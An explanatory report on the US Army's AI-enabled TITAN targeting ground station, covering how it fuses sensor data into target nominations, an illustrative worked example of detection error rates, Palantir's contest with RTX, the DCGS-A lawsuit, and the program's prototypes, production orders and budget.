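# The US Army's TITAN ground station and Palantir's contract to build it

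## What is TITAN, and how does it turn sensor data into target recommendations?

The Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) is a truck-mounted, AI-enabled ground station that the US Army uses to find targets for its long-range weapons. A ground station receives sensor data, processes it and passes the results to military units. TITAN takes in data from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors, and its software picks out objects that the Army may want to attack. Soldiers review these suggestions and send the ones they accept to "fires", the Army's word for artillery, rockets and missiles and the units that use them. Palantir, a software company, leads the group of firms that builds the system. The Army moved from prototypes to production orders in September 2026.

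Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to strike, fire, and assess the result. TITAN works on the early steps and does not fire weapons itself. It produces target nominations, which put identified objects forward to a commander or fires unit as candidates for attack. The Army mainly wants to save time. If an enemy launcher moves every hour, a location that takes two hours to reach the artillery is out of date, so the Army watches the sensor-to-shooter time, the time between a sensor detecting a target and a weapon being able to fire at it.

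### The 2019 requirement and the stations TITAN replaces

The Army's interest in TITAN began with its desire for missiles that fly much farther than its soldiers can see. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's research budget request for 2027, still has separate development lines for the Precision Strike Missile, a mid-range missile system and a hypersonic missile. Such missiles are of little use against a mobile target without a recent location for it. Richard Thompson, who leads ground-station work in the Army office that exploits national satellites, told Lee (2024), in *TITAN pre-prototype illuminates the way forward*, that "to shoot further you have to find those targets."

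The Army calls that task deep sensing, which means finding targets far beyond the line of sight, often well behind enemy lines. Forward observers, the soldiers who watch where shells land and correct the aim, cover the close fight. An officer who ran an early TITAN prototype told Lee that the system does not make them obsolete, because it covers areas too far away for them to see.

In October 2019 the Army had roughly 100 tactical ground stations, 13 operational ground stations and a few other vehicles for distributing intelligence, according to *TITAN system being developed to tie 'deep sensing' to long-range fires* (Kimmons, 2019). Brig. Gen. Rob Collins, who then ran the Army's intelligence and sensor programs, complained that some of them suited only one echelon, or level of command, and that they were not as adaptable, easy to use or mobile as the Army wanted. He wanted to replace them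 with one modular family of stations. He also expected new sensors to produce more data than intelligence soldiers could process, which was the original argument for putting machine learning in TITAN.

TITAN takes over the work of four older systems. Two of them, the Tactical Intelligence Ground Station and the larger Operational Intelligence Ground Station, belong to the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), the Army's intelligence-processing system. The other two are the Remote Ground Terminal and the Advanced Miniaturized Data Acquisition System Dissemination Vehicle. This list comes from *Tactical Intel Targeting Access Node (TITAN) EMD*, a summary of the Army's 2026 budget request by the contracting-data company HigherGov. An earlier Army account, *TITAN Brings Together Systems For Next Generation Intelligence Capabilities* (Higgins, 2021), gives the same list without the Operational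 Intelligence Ground Station.

In 2022, soldiers were still combining much of this information by hand, using spreadsheets and sticky notes and switching between systems to assemble the data on a target, according to Defense News' *Army developing TITAN system to improve sensor-to-shooter timeline* (2022). Courtney Coulter, an Army research manager, said that soldiers did this well but that it became much harder when several targets appeared at once. Coulter's team was developing a targeting application to inform TITAN's design, so this account of the old method comes from people working on its replacement. It is still plausible, because copying one grid reference between two screens takes seconds, but doing it for forty objects is much harder, especially when some of them are moving.

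Two Army officials have said that TITAN saves time, but neither gave a measured before-and-after figure. Willie Nelson spoke in 2020 of going "from hours down to minutes", but declined to tell Strout (2020), in *US Army to get two new ground station prototypes in 2022*, how fast data could travel from a satellite to a weapon. Six years later, *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (Lawrence, 2026) quoted Col. Jonathan Lipscomb, the project manager, as saying that TITAN "drastically reduces" the time.

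### The Advanced and Basic variants

TITAN comes in two main versions, which differ most importantly in how they get satellite data. The Advanced variant has a direct downlink, meaning its own antennas receive data from satellites. It uses a "space-ground component kit" derived from a prototype built by the defense company Northrop Grumman. The Basic variant, a smaller vehicle, has no direct downlink. Maj. Jermaine Wright, then TITAN's assistant product manager, said in 2022 that the antenna technology was "not there" for a vehicle that size (Edwards, 2022, *Army Eyes Basic, Advanced Variants of TITAN Intell Ground Station*). Its crew instead gets satellite data over the Army's communications network, which has backup routes.

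| | Advanced | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Medium tactical truck (the M1083 in the 2022 design) | Joint Light Tactical Vehicle |
| Satellite data | Direct downlink, plus network | Network only |
| Classification | More sensor data at higher classification levels; five enclaves | Secure communications at the "unclassified-encrypted" level |
| Echelon | Division and above | Division and below |
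| Design priority | Antennas, processing and storage | Mobility and survivability |

An enclave is a separately secured computer network, and an intelligence station needs several because data cannot move freely between classification levels. DefenseScoop's *Army queries industry to inform TITAN system production* describes the split by echelon and classification. The vehicles have not changed much since. The production order includes the same two families, according to Axios' *Army taps Palantir for 8 AI-fueled TITAN trucks* (2026), and the Advanced version still has the space-sensor link, according to Giangreco (2026) in *US Army awards $192M to Palantir, Anduril for TITAN production*. The Army has also tried the Basic equipment on a lighter vehicle.

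A Basic crew, which serves the lower echelons close to the front, is easier to move and hide, but it depends on a network that an enemy will try to jam. If the main link and its backups all fail, the crew loses its satellite data and has to work with whatever local sensors it can still reach. An Advanced crew can still receive satellite data directly, but it needs a bigger truck with more antennas.

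### From sensor to fires unit

Consider an invented case, a missile launcher parked among civilian trucks a long way behind enemy lines.

The first evidence of a target might be a satellite photograph, or a radio or radar emission that an aircraft picks up. HigherGov's *Tactical Intel Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Adv Dev*, a summary of a second budget line, lists commercial satellites, national intelligence satellites and the Army's own airborne sensors among TITAN's sources. To receive several of these streams at once, TITAN needs an antenna that can hold several links on several frequency bands. Higgins described that antenna as a critical technology in 2021, and the Army was still asking for money to mature it in its 2026 budget. For the rest of the traffic, the electronics company L3Harris supplies satellite communications and Link 16, a standard military radio link for tactical data.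 L3Harris' marketing document *Target Earlier, Fire Faster* says the program requires eight simultaneous network connections, which operators manage from one screen. Public descriptions do not cover which satellites feed the system, how often they pass over a given place, or how old an image is when it reaches the truck.

Next, software has to find the launcher in the image and work out its coordinates. Col. Christopher Anderson, the project manager in 2021, told Higgins that TITAN would give the Army "automated target recognition, identification, and geolocation" from several sensors at the same time. Roughly, recognition sorts an object into a class, such as a truck or a launcher, identification narrows it to a type, and geolocation gives its position on the ground. Anderson was describing a system under development, and the Army has said little about what it then built. Public sources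 do not name the models or the kinds of object they can detect. They also lack the figures an outsider would need to judge the models: how often they miss a real target, how often they flag something harmless, and how far off their coordinates are. Coordinate error matters as much as the other two because a missile sent to the wrong coordinates can miss a correctly identified target.

Fusion, which happens after or alongside detection, combines data from different sensors into one estimate of what and where an object is. For example, an intercepted signal may show that a radar is switched on somewhere in an area, and a photograph may show the vehicles there, but neither alone shows which vehicle carries the radar. If the position, time and type of equipment agree, software can treat the two observations as one object and attach the precise location from the photograph to the identity from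 the signal. If they disagree, or if the vehicle moved between the photograph and the intercept, a careless match produces a report that identifies the wrong vehicle with high confidence. Army officials told Lawrence that TITAN fused imagery and signals intelligence at an exercise in the summer of 2026 and that this increased targeting accuracy, but they did not say by how much or how the matching works.

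The analyst then sees a recommendation. Maj. Dell Barnes, a TITAN product manager, compared the job to searching a basket of needles for one particular needle. He told Lawrence that ten years ago an analyst had to look at every needle, but now the software discards those that lack the right characteristics and presents recommendations of "higher probability". That wording implies some kind of score, but Barnes did not say whether the analyst sees the score, a ranked list, or only the objects above a cutoff. With a ranked list, an analyst who has time can read further down and find a launcher in fortieth place. If a cutoff excluded that launcher, the analyst would not know there was anything to check.

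Finally, the analyst approves or denies the nomination, and an approved target goes to a fires unit, where a commander decides whether to act on it. In the 2026 exercise, the nominations traveled over the data mesh of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new battlefield data and command network. A data mesh lets many separate computers share data without sending everything through one central store. NGC2's mesh uses Lattice, from the defense company Anduril, and Palantir's Foundry, under a baseline that the U.S. Army announced in June 2026. It is unclear from public accounts what information accompanies a nomination. A fires unit could check the reasoning behind a nomination if it received the photograph, the intercept and the time of each, but not if it received only coordinates.

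### A worked example of fusion

The missing error rates matter because real targets are rare among the things a sensor detects. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe TITAN's performance.

Suppose the sensors cover 10,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. A detector catches 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It finds 18 of the 20 targets but also flags about 100 of the other 9,980 objects. Only about 15% of its roughly 118 flags are right.

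A second sensor of equal quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, would confirm 90% of the 18 true detections (about 16) and repeat only 1% of the 100 false alarms (about 1). If only the objects that both sensors flagged were nominated, about 94% of the nominations would be correct.

The odds give the same result. Before any sensor data is considered, the odds that a given object is a target are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. A target is 90 times as likely to be flagged as anything else (90% against 1%), so one flag multiplies the odds by 90, to 90 to 499. A second independent flag multiplies them by 90 again, to 8,100 to 499. But requiring both sensors to flag an object misses about two more real targets than using one sensor. Nominating anything that either sensor flags finds nearly all 20 targets but also produces about 200 false alarms.

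| Rule | Real targets nominated | False alarms | Share of nominations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Either sensor | 20 | 199 | 9% |
| Both sensors | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| Both sensors, with 20 decoys that fool both | 16 | 21 | 44% |

The last row shows what happens when the sensors' errors are not independent. The second multiplication by 90 is valid only if an object that fooled the first sensor has no more than the usual 1% chance of fooling the second. A cloud shadow that looks like a launcher in a photograph meets that condition, because it emits no radio signals. But an enemy can fool both sensors by parking a dummy launcher in a field and putting a transmitter beside it. If just 20 of the 9,980 harmless objects are decoys of this quality, both sensors flag all of them, and more than half of the nominations are wrong. The software would still report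 that the two sensors agree. To separate the decoys from the launchers, the Army would need other evidence that the enemy did not think to fake, such as heat from an engine or tracks in the mud.

The assumption can also be wrong in the other direction for real targets. A launcher crew that keeps its radios off and its vehicle under a net hides from both sensors at once, so the share of targets that both detect could be far below the 81% in the example.

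The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the objects are real targets. With 200 targets among the 10,000 instead of 20, the single detector makes 180 correct flags and 98 false ones, so about 65% of its flags are right, with the same software. A success rate from an exercise ground full of mock launchers would therefore be a poor guide to performance on a crowded road in wartime, unless the Army also published how many targets and other objects the exercise included.

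### Project Linchpin and the supply of models

The Army planned to get TITAN's detection models from several suppliers, mainly through Project Linchpin. It conceived Linchpin in 2022 as a safe way to keep adding AI from government and industry to its programs. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted Bharat Patel, the project's product lead, as saying that it dealt with "all the boring parts of AI", meaning infrastructure, standards, governance and process. The Army wanted a central project partly because, as one of its managers told Defense One (2023), good ideas tend to disappear when their sponsors change jobs unless they become a "program of record", which has an established place in the budget. The Army planned for Linchpin to reach that status by 2026, with TITAN as its first user.

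Linchpin's pipeline starts with collecting, storing and checking large sets of sensor data, according to European Security & Defence (2025). Engineers prepare the data, train models in a secure environment, and send them to cloud systems and battlefield networks. They then monitor how each model performs in use and refine it with feedback from soldiers. For the launcher in the example above, engineers would use labeled pictures of launchers to train a detector that runs on a TITAN truck. If analysts rejected a false alarm, the rejection could become training data for the next version, though it is not clear that TITAN records rejections for that purpose. If the monitoring works as described, the Army already has error rates that it has not published.

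Linchpin was never TITAN's only source of models. The 2026 budget request, as summarized by HigherGov, funds a separate environment for delivering models to TITAN. The algorithms come from across the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and engineers then tune them for Army use. The request lists Linchpin alongside "other government sources". Public accounts do not make clear whether any delivered TITAN runs a Linchpin model.

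Linchpin's status in 2026 is also uncertain. In October 2025 Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, the new head of the Army's intelligence and sensor programs, said that Linchpin would "probably get rebranded" as "AI and ML tools". The Army would fold it into its next-generation network, but Chaney did not expect the Army to give up the capability (Minadeo, 2025, *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*). The April 2026 budget request fits that plan. It has lines for TITAN but none called Linchpin, and it opens new Army lines for command-and-control applications, data and infrastructure, worth about $859 million together. This is weak evidence, since the request shows only broad lines, which can fund a smaller project without naming it.

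NGC2 seems to be taking on the same work. Army officials want it to accept new models quickly and to let soldiers fine-tune them in the field, where computing power is scarce, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. A separate effort, Project ARIA, also aims to deliver AI models to tactical units, according to Song (2026) in *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA*. Linchpin's functions most likely continue within NGC2 under another name, but this is an inference from Chaney's remark and the budget lines. Even if it is correct, it is unclear who now checks a model before it reaches a TITAN crew.

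## How did Palantir beat RTX, and what did it win in 2024?

Palantir beat RTX, the defense company formerly called Raytheon, in a three-year contest to build TITAN. Each company designed a station and built a prototype, and soldiers tried both. The two had already competed over DCGS-A, the older Army intelligence system that TITAN partly replaces, and Palantir entered that competition only after suing the Army.

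### The DCGS-A lawsuit

By the mid-2010s the data architecture of DCGS-A was more than ten years old and close to obsolete, according to *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, a 2018 decision by the Federal Circuit appeals court. The Army planned a new version, Increment 2, and had to choose between buying a data platform and paying a contractor to develop one. Palantir wanted to sell the Army Gotham, a commercial product that combines data from separate databases.

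The Army's own studies favored buying at least part of the system commercially. In July 2014 MITRE, a nonprofit research organization working for the Army, recommended starting with a commercial cloud service and a commercial data platform. A year later an Army analysis also favored a mix of commercial and custom software. But that same month the Army's market researchers concluded that it could not buy Increment 2 commercially because the market did not offer data fusion, intelligence support for cyber operations, or an upgrade to the system's shared backbone. They gave no analysis for any of these three claims. In December 2015 the Army asked for bids to develop the system, a procurement worth $206 million according to *Palantir Wins Challenge To $206M Army Deal* (Wilson, 2016).

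Palantir first protested to the Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts, and lost. On June 30, 2016, it sued in the Court of Federal Claims. It relied on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires an agency to use its market research to determine whether a commercial product meets its needs, or would if the product were modified or the agency reasonably adjusted its requirements. The government produced a written justification for its decision one day after Palantir sued.

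Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled for Palantir on October 31, 2016. She barred the Army from awarding the contract until it complied with the law, and the Federal Circuit upheld her decision in September 2018. Defense Daily reported at the time of the first ruling that the Army had spent 15 years and $6 billion on the system. Sen. John McCain later gave a figure of $3 billion.

The Army lost because it had ruled out commercial products without explaining why. The courts did not order it to buy Gotham or find that Gotham would do the job. The Army had rated Palantir only "partially capable" of data fusion in 2014, and the appeal judges wrote only that Gotham "may" provide it. Lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling would change. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Palantir* (2018) suggested that the case might be among the decade's most significant procurement precedents. The procurement scholar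 Steven Schooner, in *Commercial Products and Services*, saw the revival of an old requirement but asked in his subtitle whether it was "much ado about nothing".

The Army ran the TITAN competition much as it had run an earlier one between Palantir and Raytheon, for an intelligence system called DCGS-A. Defense One's *Army announces long-awaited DCGS contract* (2018) reported that the Army put both companies on a ten-year contract in March 2018, with a ceiling of $876 million. Soldiers tried both products, and some parachuted out of airplanes with reinforced laptops running Palantir's software. The companies then revised their products. The Los Angeles Times' *Palantir wins bid to build Army intelligence system* (2019), a reprinted Washington Post report, said the Army chose Palantir a year after awarding the contract. Doug Philippone, who led Palantir's defense business, said the company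 had always been confident it would win if it could adjust its technology after hearing from soldiers.

### The TITAN competition, 2021 to 2024

| Phase | Start and length | Payment | What the Army ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | January 2021, 12 months | $8.5 million to each company | A full system design |
| Competitive prototyping | June 2022, 14 months | $36 million to each company | One Advanced prototype from each |
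| Prototype maturation | March 2024, 24 months | $178.4 million to Palantir | Five Advanced and five Basic prototypes, plus new technology |

When the design phase began, Palantir estimated that all four phases could be worth about $250 million. In late 2021, Palantir and RTX put their designs through a technical demonstration and a critical design review, in which engineers check whether a design is ready to build. More than 140 intelligence analysts and maintainers took part in soldier touchpoints, sessions in which soldiers try a system under development and developers change the design based on their comments. The participants worked mainly on the screens and the order of tasks, according to the U.S. Army.

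For the next phase, the Army paid each company a fixed price for one Advanced prototype. It asked neither for a Basic one, so it later chose a builder for the smaller vehicle based on the larger one. In the summer of 2023, soldiers tried the two prototypes and the Army ran an acceptance test of technical performance and usability, C4ISRNET reported. The Army announced on March 6, 2024, that it had chosen Palantir.

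By then the Army had committed $44.5 million to each company, or $89 million in total. Half of that went to a station it did not choose, but funding both let the Army compare two working systems instead of two written proposals.

### What the two companies offered

RTX proposed a medium tactical truck carrying a shelter, workstations for soldiers and a kit for receiving satellite data. Its software would recognize targets automatically and learn an enemy's normal behavior, or "pattern of life", so that a change could trigger an alert. Scott McGleish, an RTX executive, gave Breaking Defense the example of an adversary who usually turns left but this time turns right. In a demonstration, the company had used machine-learning models to process data from five types of sensor in real time, according to ASDNews' *Raytheon Technologies Awarded Next Phase for US Army TITAN Program* (2022).

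RTX had seven partners in June 2021, as Sandra Erwin of SpaceNews reported. Algorithmia and C3.ai worked on data analytics, Esri on mapping software, and General Dynamics on the vehicle. Collins Aerospace and L3Harris supplied communications, and Curtiss-Wright supplied network equipment.

The company's main selling point was its experience with sensors and weapons. "We own the whole kill chain," McGleish said, adding that every sensor feeding the system was a Raytheon product. He expected soldiers to cross-check the alerts at first and to trust them more as the system trained on its own outputs. This training helps only if someone corrects the outputs first, because otherwise a model can learn its own mistakes.

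Palantir built its entry around its own fusion software and attached other companies' equipment to it. The Army could add or remove products such as SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, according to Mönch's *First AI/ML-enabled Intelligence Ground Station*. Palantir executive Bryant Choung said in Breaking Defense's *Palantir wins contract for Army TITAN next-gen targeting system* that the company could move the station to another vehicle if soldiers preferred one. Palantir also designed the station to start up and shut down quickly, so that a unit could leave before a counterattack.

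Openness by itself is unlikely to explain why Palantir won, because both companies promised an open architecture, which uses standard connections so that the Army can plug in parts from different suppliers. McHale reported that the Army had asked for this at an industry day in January 2021. Curtiss-Wright brought several open hardware standards to RTX's team, and Palantir had a partner working on one of the same standards. L3Harris was on RTX's team in 2021 and on Palantir's in 2022.

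Northrop Grumman built separate TITAN vehicles outside this contest. Strout reported that in 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and the Army's national-satellite office hired the company to build two prototypes for receiving satellite data. The company delivered a preliminary version, the "pre-prototype", for the 2022 Project Convergence exercise (Northrop Grumman, 2022). Lee reported that one of the Army's Multi-Domain Task Forces was using it by March 2024 and that the Army planned to move its satellite functions into the main TITAN program. Reports of a "TITAN" at the 2022 exercise therefore refer to Northrop's vehicle, not Palantir's or RTX's.

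### The missing scores

The Army published very little about why it preferred Palantir. Its award notice, *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype* (Nesaw, 2024), mentions only that Palantir delivered an Advanced prototype based on operational requirements and soldiers' feedback, and that the Army evaluated the prototypes at a "capstone demonstration". The Army had asked RTX for the same thing.

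The Army never published the scores, the weight it gave each criterion, the prices the two companies proposed for the next phase, or what soldiers thought of RTX's station. It is also unclear whether "technical performance" included target recognition. If it did, the Army has error rates for both systems on the same test. If the term mainly covered radios, computers and processing speed, Palantir could have won with a system that was worse at recognizing targets. Outsiders know much more about the Army's reasoning on DCGS-A, because the lawsuit brought its internal studies before a judge.

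Palantir attributes its win to listening to soldiers. Choung told Defense News that regular touchpoints had helped the company include the capabilities soldiers most needed. This is plausible, given how Palantir won DCGS-A, but RTX also revised its design after touchpoints. Some officials may have had doubts about Palantir's engineering. L3Harris wrote in 2025 that Palantir had "assuaged any government concern" about whether a relative newcomer could deliver such a complex design. L3Harris is a Palantir subcontractor, so its statement is better evidence that the doubts existed than that Palantir resolved them.

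### The March 2024 agreement

The $178.4 million paid for development work as well as ten prototypes, so dividing it by ten does not give the price of one truck. Col. Christopher Anderson, the project manager, told Defense Daily that the "new critical technologies" in the agreement included algorithms from Project Linchpin, new antennas, and rugged servers and processors.

The award was for prototyping, although news reports have often described it as a production contract. Breaking Defense reported that Palantir had won "the right to produce" TITAN, but expected full production only around fiscal year 2026. Schere (2024), in *Army awards Palantir OTA for TITAN prototyping*, correctly described it as a prototyping award, and Palantir called the work the "Prototype Maturation Phase". The Army planned to decide by 2026 whether to produce TITAN. It had not set a quantity, and the widely repeated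 figure of 100 to 150 stations was Palantir's estimate. The first production orders came in September 2026.

Still, the award gave Palantir a large advantage. The Army had said in 2022 that the winner would prepare TITAN for production, and RTX was now out of the program. Federal law (10 U.S.C. 4022) also lets the Pentagon give a production award without another competition to the company that completed a competitively awarded prototype.

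That law covers other transaction agreements (OTAs), which the Army used in all three phases. Ordinary contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, which includes many standard clauses. OTAs fall outside that rulebook, so the two sides can negotiate more of the terms. The Pentagon uses OTAs to build prototypes faster and to attract companies that do little defense work. Erwin wrote that OTAs require contractors to invest in the project, but the law also allows them under other conditions, such as when a nontraditional contractor has a significant role. The companies did not say in their announcements how much of their own money they spent.

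### A software company as prime contractor

Palantir was the prime contractor, the company answerable to the government for the whole system, with other firms working under it. Its original 2024 team had seven members:

| Partner | Role |
|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman | Satellite data kit, which it developed under its separate agreement |
| Anduril | Hardware design and manufacturing |
| L3Harris | Communications |
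| Pacific Defense | Open hardware standards; smaller and lighter equipment |
| Strategic Technology Consulting | Shared digital engineering records |
| World Wide Technology | Computing equipment |
| Sierra Nevada Corporation | Not specified in the award announcements |

Defense Advancement's *Pacific Defense to Continue on Team Palantir for TITAN Program* describes Pacific Defense's role, and Defense and Munitions describes the role of Strategic Technology Consulting.

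When Palantir won DCGS-A in 2019, industry experts called it the first Silicon Valley software company to lead a program of record, and even that contract required hardware and software together, according to Defense Daily's *Palantir, Raytheon To Share $876 Million Contract For Army Battle Management System*. OODA Loop's *Palantir Is Delivering AI-Laden Trucks to the Army* is therefore wrong to call TITAN the first time a software company had worked as a prime defense contractor. Choung said only that Palantir "might be the first software prime".

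With TITAN, the Army made a software company responsible for a truck full of antennas, radios and computers, and put established defense manufacturers under it. In Axios' *Palantir's AI-fueled TITAN trucks are rolling into U.S. Army hands* (2025), Akash Jain, who runs Palantir's US government business, described this as building the hardware around the software and said that "Palantir does not bend metal". He sees the advantage in being able to keep improving the system after delivery. In 2021, RTX executive David Appel had made the case for an experienced defense company, telling McHale that having the right technology was "entirely different" from knowing how to integrate, deploy and manage a system over time.

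The Army later gave Anduril its own order for the production hardware, Lawrence reported, so Palantir may have been responsible for the entire truck only during the prototype phase.

### Dependence on Palantir

Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the US military rents too much of its AI. One of their main examples is the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform that Palantir owns and licenses to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. They argue that renting limits the military's control over the models and data behind its decisions, and that relying on one vendor can make it hard to switch to a better product. They would still have the government buy commercial technology, but want it to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain important parts of its AI, especially the data systems.

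TITAN's terms may differ from Maven's. But the Army also chose Palantir for DCGS-A and uses its software in NGC2, so a dispute with the company could affect several connected systems.

The Army's answer to this problem is open architecture. A program description published by Army Recognition calls the open design and data management TITAN's "most significant contribution" to intelligence work. Standard connections should make it easier to replace a radio, an antenna or a detection model. They help less with the fusion software, which Palantir's 2022 announcement called the "critical backbone". To replace that software, another company would need to know how it organizes data, and the Army would need the right to share the code or documentation.

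Under the standard defense clauses for noncommercial technology, the government can get unlimited rights, rights for government purposes, or limited rights, depending on who funded the work and the type of data, according to the U.S. Army's *The Right Balance*. An OTA does not have to use those clauses. The award announcements do not specify which rights the Army obtained in TITAN's software, or who owns the records of analysts accepting and rejecting the software's suggestions. Those records would be useful for training a competitor's model.

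In the DCGS-A case, Palantir argued that the Army should buy a finished platform instead of paying to develop a new one. Buying a finished platform can save years of development, but the buyer usually gets a license while the seller keeps the code. If the Army acquired TITAN's core software that way, it could change the truck, antennas and radios and still need Palantir to change the software that connects them.

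## What has the Army received, tested and paid for since 2024?

By late August 2026 the Army had received all ten prototypes it ordered from Palantir in 2024. On September 1 it announced orders for eight production systems, worth $192 million.

### Ten prototypes

The first truck, an Advanced prototype, arrived at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state in July 2024. The 1st Multi-Domain Task Force, a unit designed to fight across land, air, sea, space and cyberspace, took it over on December 18. According to *1st Multi-Domain Task Force (MDTF) Adopts TITAN* (Glidewell, 2024), the Army's project office finished integrating and testing the system and trained its users in between.

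Palantir had delivered two systems by March 2025, a year into its 24-month agreement, as Albon (2025) reported in *Palantir delivers first 2 next-gen targeting systems to Army*. Officials told Lawrence in late August 2026 that all ten systems had arrived. They did not say when the last one arrived, so it is unclear whether Palantir met the March 2026 deadline.

The Army keeps nine of the ten prototypes "for operational use", according to an Army statement quoted in OODA Loop's *The Army Awards Palantir and Anduril $192M*. The statement does not account for the tenth, which may be a test or training vehicle. The eight production systems will bring the number in use to 17.

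### The light-vehicle version

The Army received five Advanced and five Basic prototypes, as agreed in 2024. Three of the Basic systems are on the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV), as planned, but the Army chose a lighter truck, the Infantry Squad Vehicle-Utility, for the other two. Officials told Lawrence that soldiers' feedback had led them to make TITAN "vehicle agnostic", so that commanders could install it in a wider range of vehicles.

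Another possible reason is that the Army may have stopped buying new JLTVs, which would be a problem if TITAN Basic fitted only that truck. The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's list of planned equipment purchases, shows Army spending on new JLTVs falling from $628 million in fiscal 2025 to $345 million in 2026, with nothing requested for 2027. The line for ground mobility vehicles, which includes the Infantry Squad Vehicle, grows from $246 million in 2026 to $527 million in 2027. Officials have not given this as their reason, though, and the new production order still puts the Basic systems on JLTVs.

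A lighter truck has less room for computers, batteries and cooling. Officials did not say how much processing power, if any, the Army gave up to fit TITAN on the smaller vehicle. Col. Jonathan Lipscomb, the project manager, said the Army would soon start another round of rapid prototyping to try more configurations and ways of transporting the system.

### The September 2026 orders

The Army ordered four Advanced and four Basic systems, for delivery within 18 months, or by about March 2028. Palantir received $127 million and Anduril $65 million. The Army expects to place another production order in fiscal 2027, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders*.

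Anduril will build the shelters and hardware in Costa Mesa, California, including the power and cooling systems and the operators' equipment. Palantir supplies the software and leads the team. Its announcement names five of its seven partners from 2024 and omits Northrop Grumman and Pacific Defense. The list may be incomplete, but Northrop developed the satellite kit for the Advanced variant, and it is unclear who will supply that kit for the production trucks.

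The Army used a different contract for each company. Army Contracting Command gave Palantir a "prime agreement" for production, according to a company statement in Intelligence Community News' *Palantir to Deliver TITANs to Army*. Soldier Systems' *Anduril to Deliver Hardware and Shelter Integration for Army’s TITAN Program* explains that Anduril's order came through the Army Enterprise Agreement, a general contract for the company's products. The Army signed that agreement in March 2026 to replace more than 120 separate purchasing actions (U.S. Army, 2026). It runs for up to ten years and has a ceiling of $20 billion, which the Army is not obliged to spend.

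The enterprise contract sets prices in advance and eliminates pass-through charges, the markups a prime contractor can add to a subcontractor's bill. This may be why the Army bought the TITAN hardware directly from Anduril instead of through Palantir. Palantir says it still oversees manufacturing and delivery of the whole system. But because Anduril now has its own order from the Army, it could be harder to decide which company has to fix a truck that fails because its hardware and software do not work together.

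It is unclear whether any other company could bid to produce TITAN. In August 2024 the Army asked industry for ideas on producing, updating and supporting it, to "help scope a future contract activity", according to Intelligence Community News' *Army posts another TITAN RFI*. The questions covered hardware, software, integration and intellectual property, which suggests the Army was at least considering alternatives to its arrangement with Palantir. The companies' 2026 announcements do not mention rival bids. The law on prototype agreements may have let the Army skip a second competition. The Army promised that Anduril's enterprise contract would not replace competition on "future programs", but TITAN was already under way.

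### The cost of each system

The Army's 2024 request to industry included a possible production run of 94 systems, about 36 Advanced and 58 Basic. A program spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Army expected to invest $1 billion to $1.5 billion between fiscal 2026 and 2031, but called the quantities "potential". Dividing each total by the number of systems gives these averages:

| | Total | Systems | Share that are Advanced | Average per system |
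|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 prototype agreement | $178.4 million | 10 | 50% | $17.8 million |
| 2024 production estimate | $1–1.5 billion | 94 | 38% | $10.6–16.0 million |
| 2026 production orders | $192 million | 8 | 50% | $24.0 million |

The average production system costs about 35% more than the average prototype, even though the prototype figure includes development. Some of the difference arises because the two figures cover different things. The prototype average leaves out the $44.5 million the Army had already paid Palantir during the competition, which would raise it to $22.3 million. It also leaves out Northrop's separate agreement for the satellite kit. The 2026 orders pay for adding new technologies and getting the systems to units, as well as for building them. It is unclear whether any of the averages include the trucks, which the Army buys through separate budget lines.

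The mix of variants explains part of the gap between the 2026 orders and the cheaper 2024 estimate. It does not explain why production costs more than prototyping, because half of the systems were Advanced in both the prototype and production batches. If an Advanced system costs twice as much as a Basic one, an average of $24 million means $32 million for an Advanced and $16 million for a Basic. At those prices, the 94 systems in the estimate would average $22.1 million. Even if Basic systems were free and each Advanced one cost $48 million, the average would be $18.4 million, still above the top of the Army's estimate.

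So the 2024 estimate covered less than the 2026 orders do, or it was too low, or the Army expects later systems to be much cheaper. To buy all 94 for $1.5 billion, the Army would have to get the remaining 86 for an average of about $15.2 million each, 37% less than the average for the first eight. Larger orders usually lower the price because the manufacturer can spread its fixed costs over more systems, but a drop that large would be hard with so few.

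Palantir gets about $15.9 million per system and Anduril $8.1 million. The software's price can't be worked out from this split either, because Palantir's share also pays for its other partners' work, such as L3Harris' communications equipment.

### The budget and Congress

TITAN's money is moving from development to purchases. The Department of War has two development lines for the program, which the table below combines.

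| Fiscal year | Procurement | Development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | None | $153.4 million | $153.4 million |
| 2026, enacted | $236.3 million | $47.4 million | $283.7 million |
| 2027, requested | $368.7 million | $39.9 million | $408.6 million |

Some of the remaining development money pays for software upgrades, according to HigherGov.

If the September orders came out of the 2026 procurement budget, as their timing suggests, they used about 81% of it. The 2027 request would buy about 15 more systems at $24 million each. This estimate is rough because the Department of War lists no quantity for TITAN in either year, and procurement money can also pay for items such as spare parts. The 2026 budget and 2027 request total $605 million, which is 40% to 60% of what the Army expected in 2024 to invest over six years.

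Congress had not settled the 2027 figure when the Congressional Research Service, which advises its members, reviewed the defense budget in the summer of 2026. Congress had passed neither the authorization act, which approves programs and amounts, nor the appropriations act, which provides the money.

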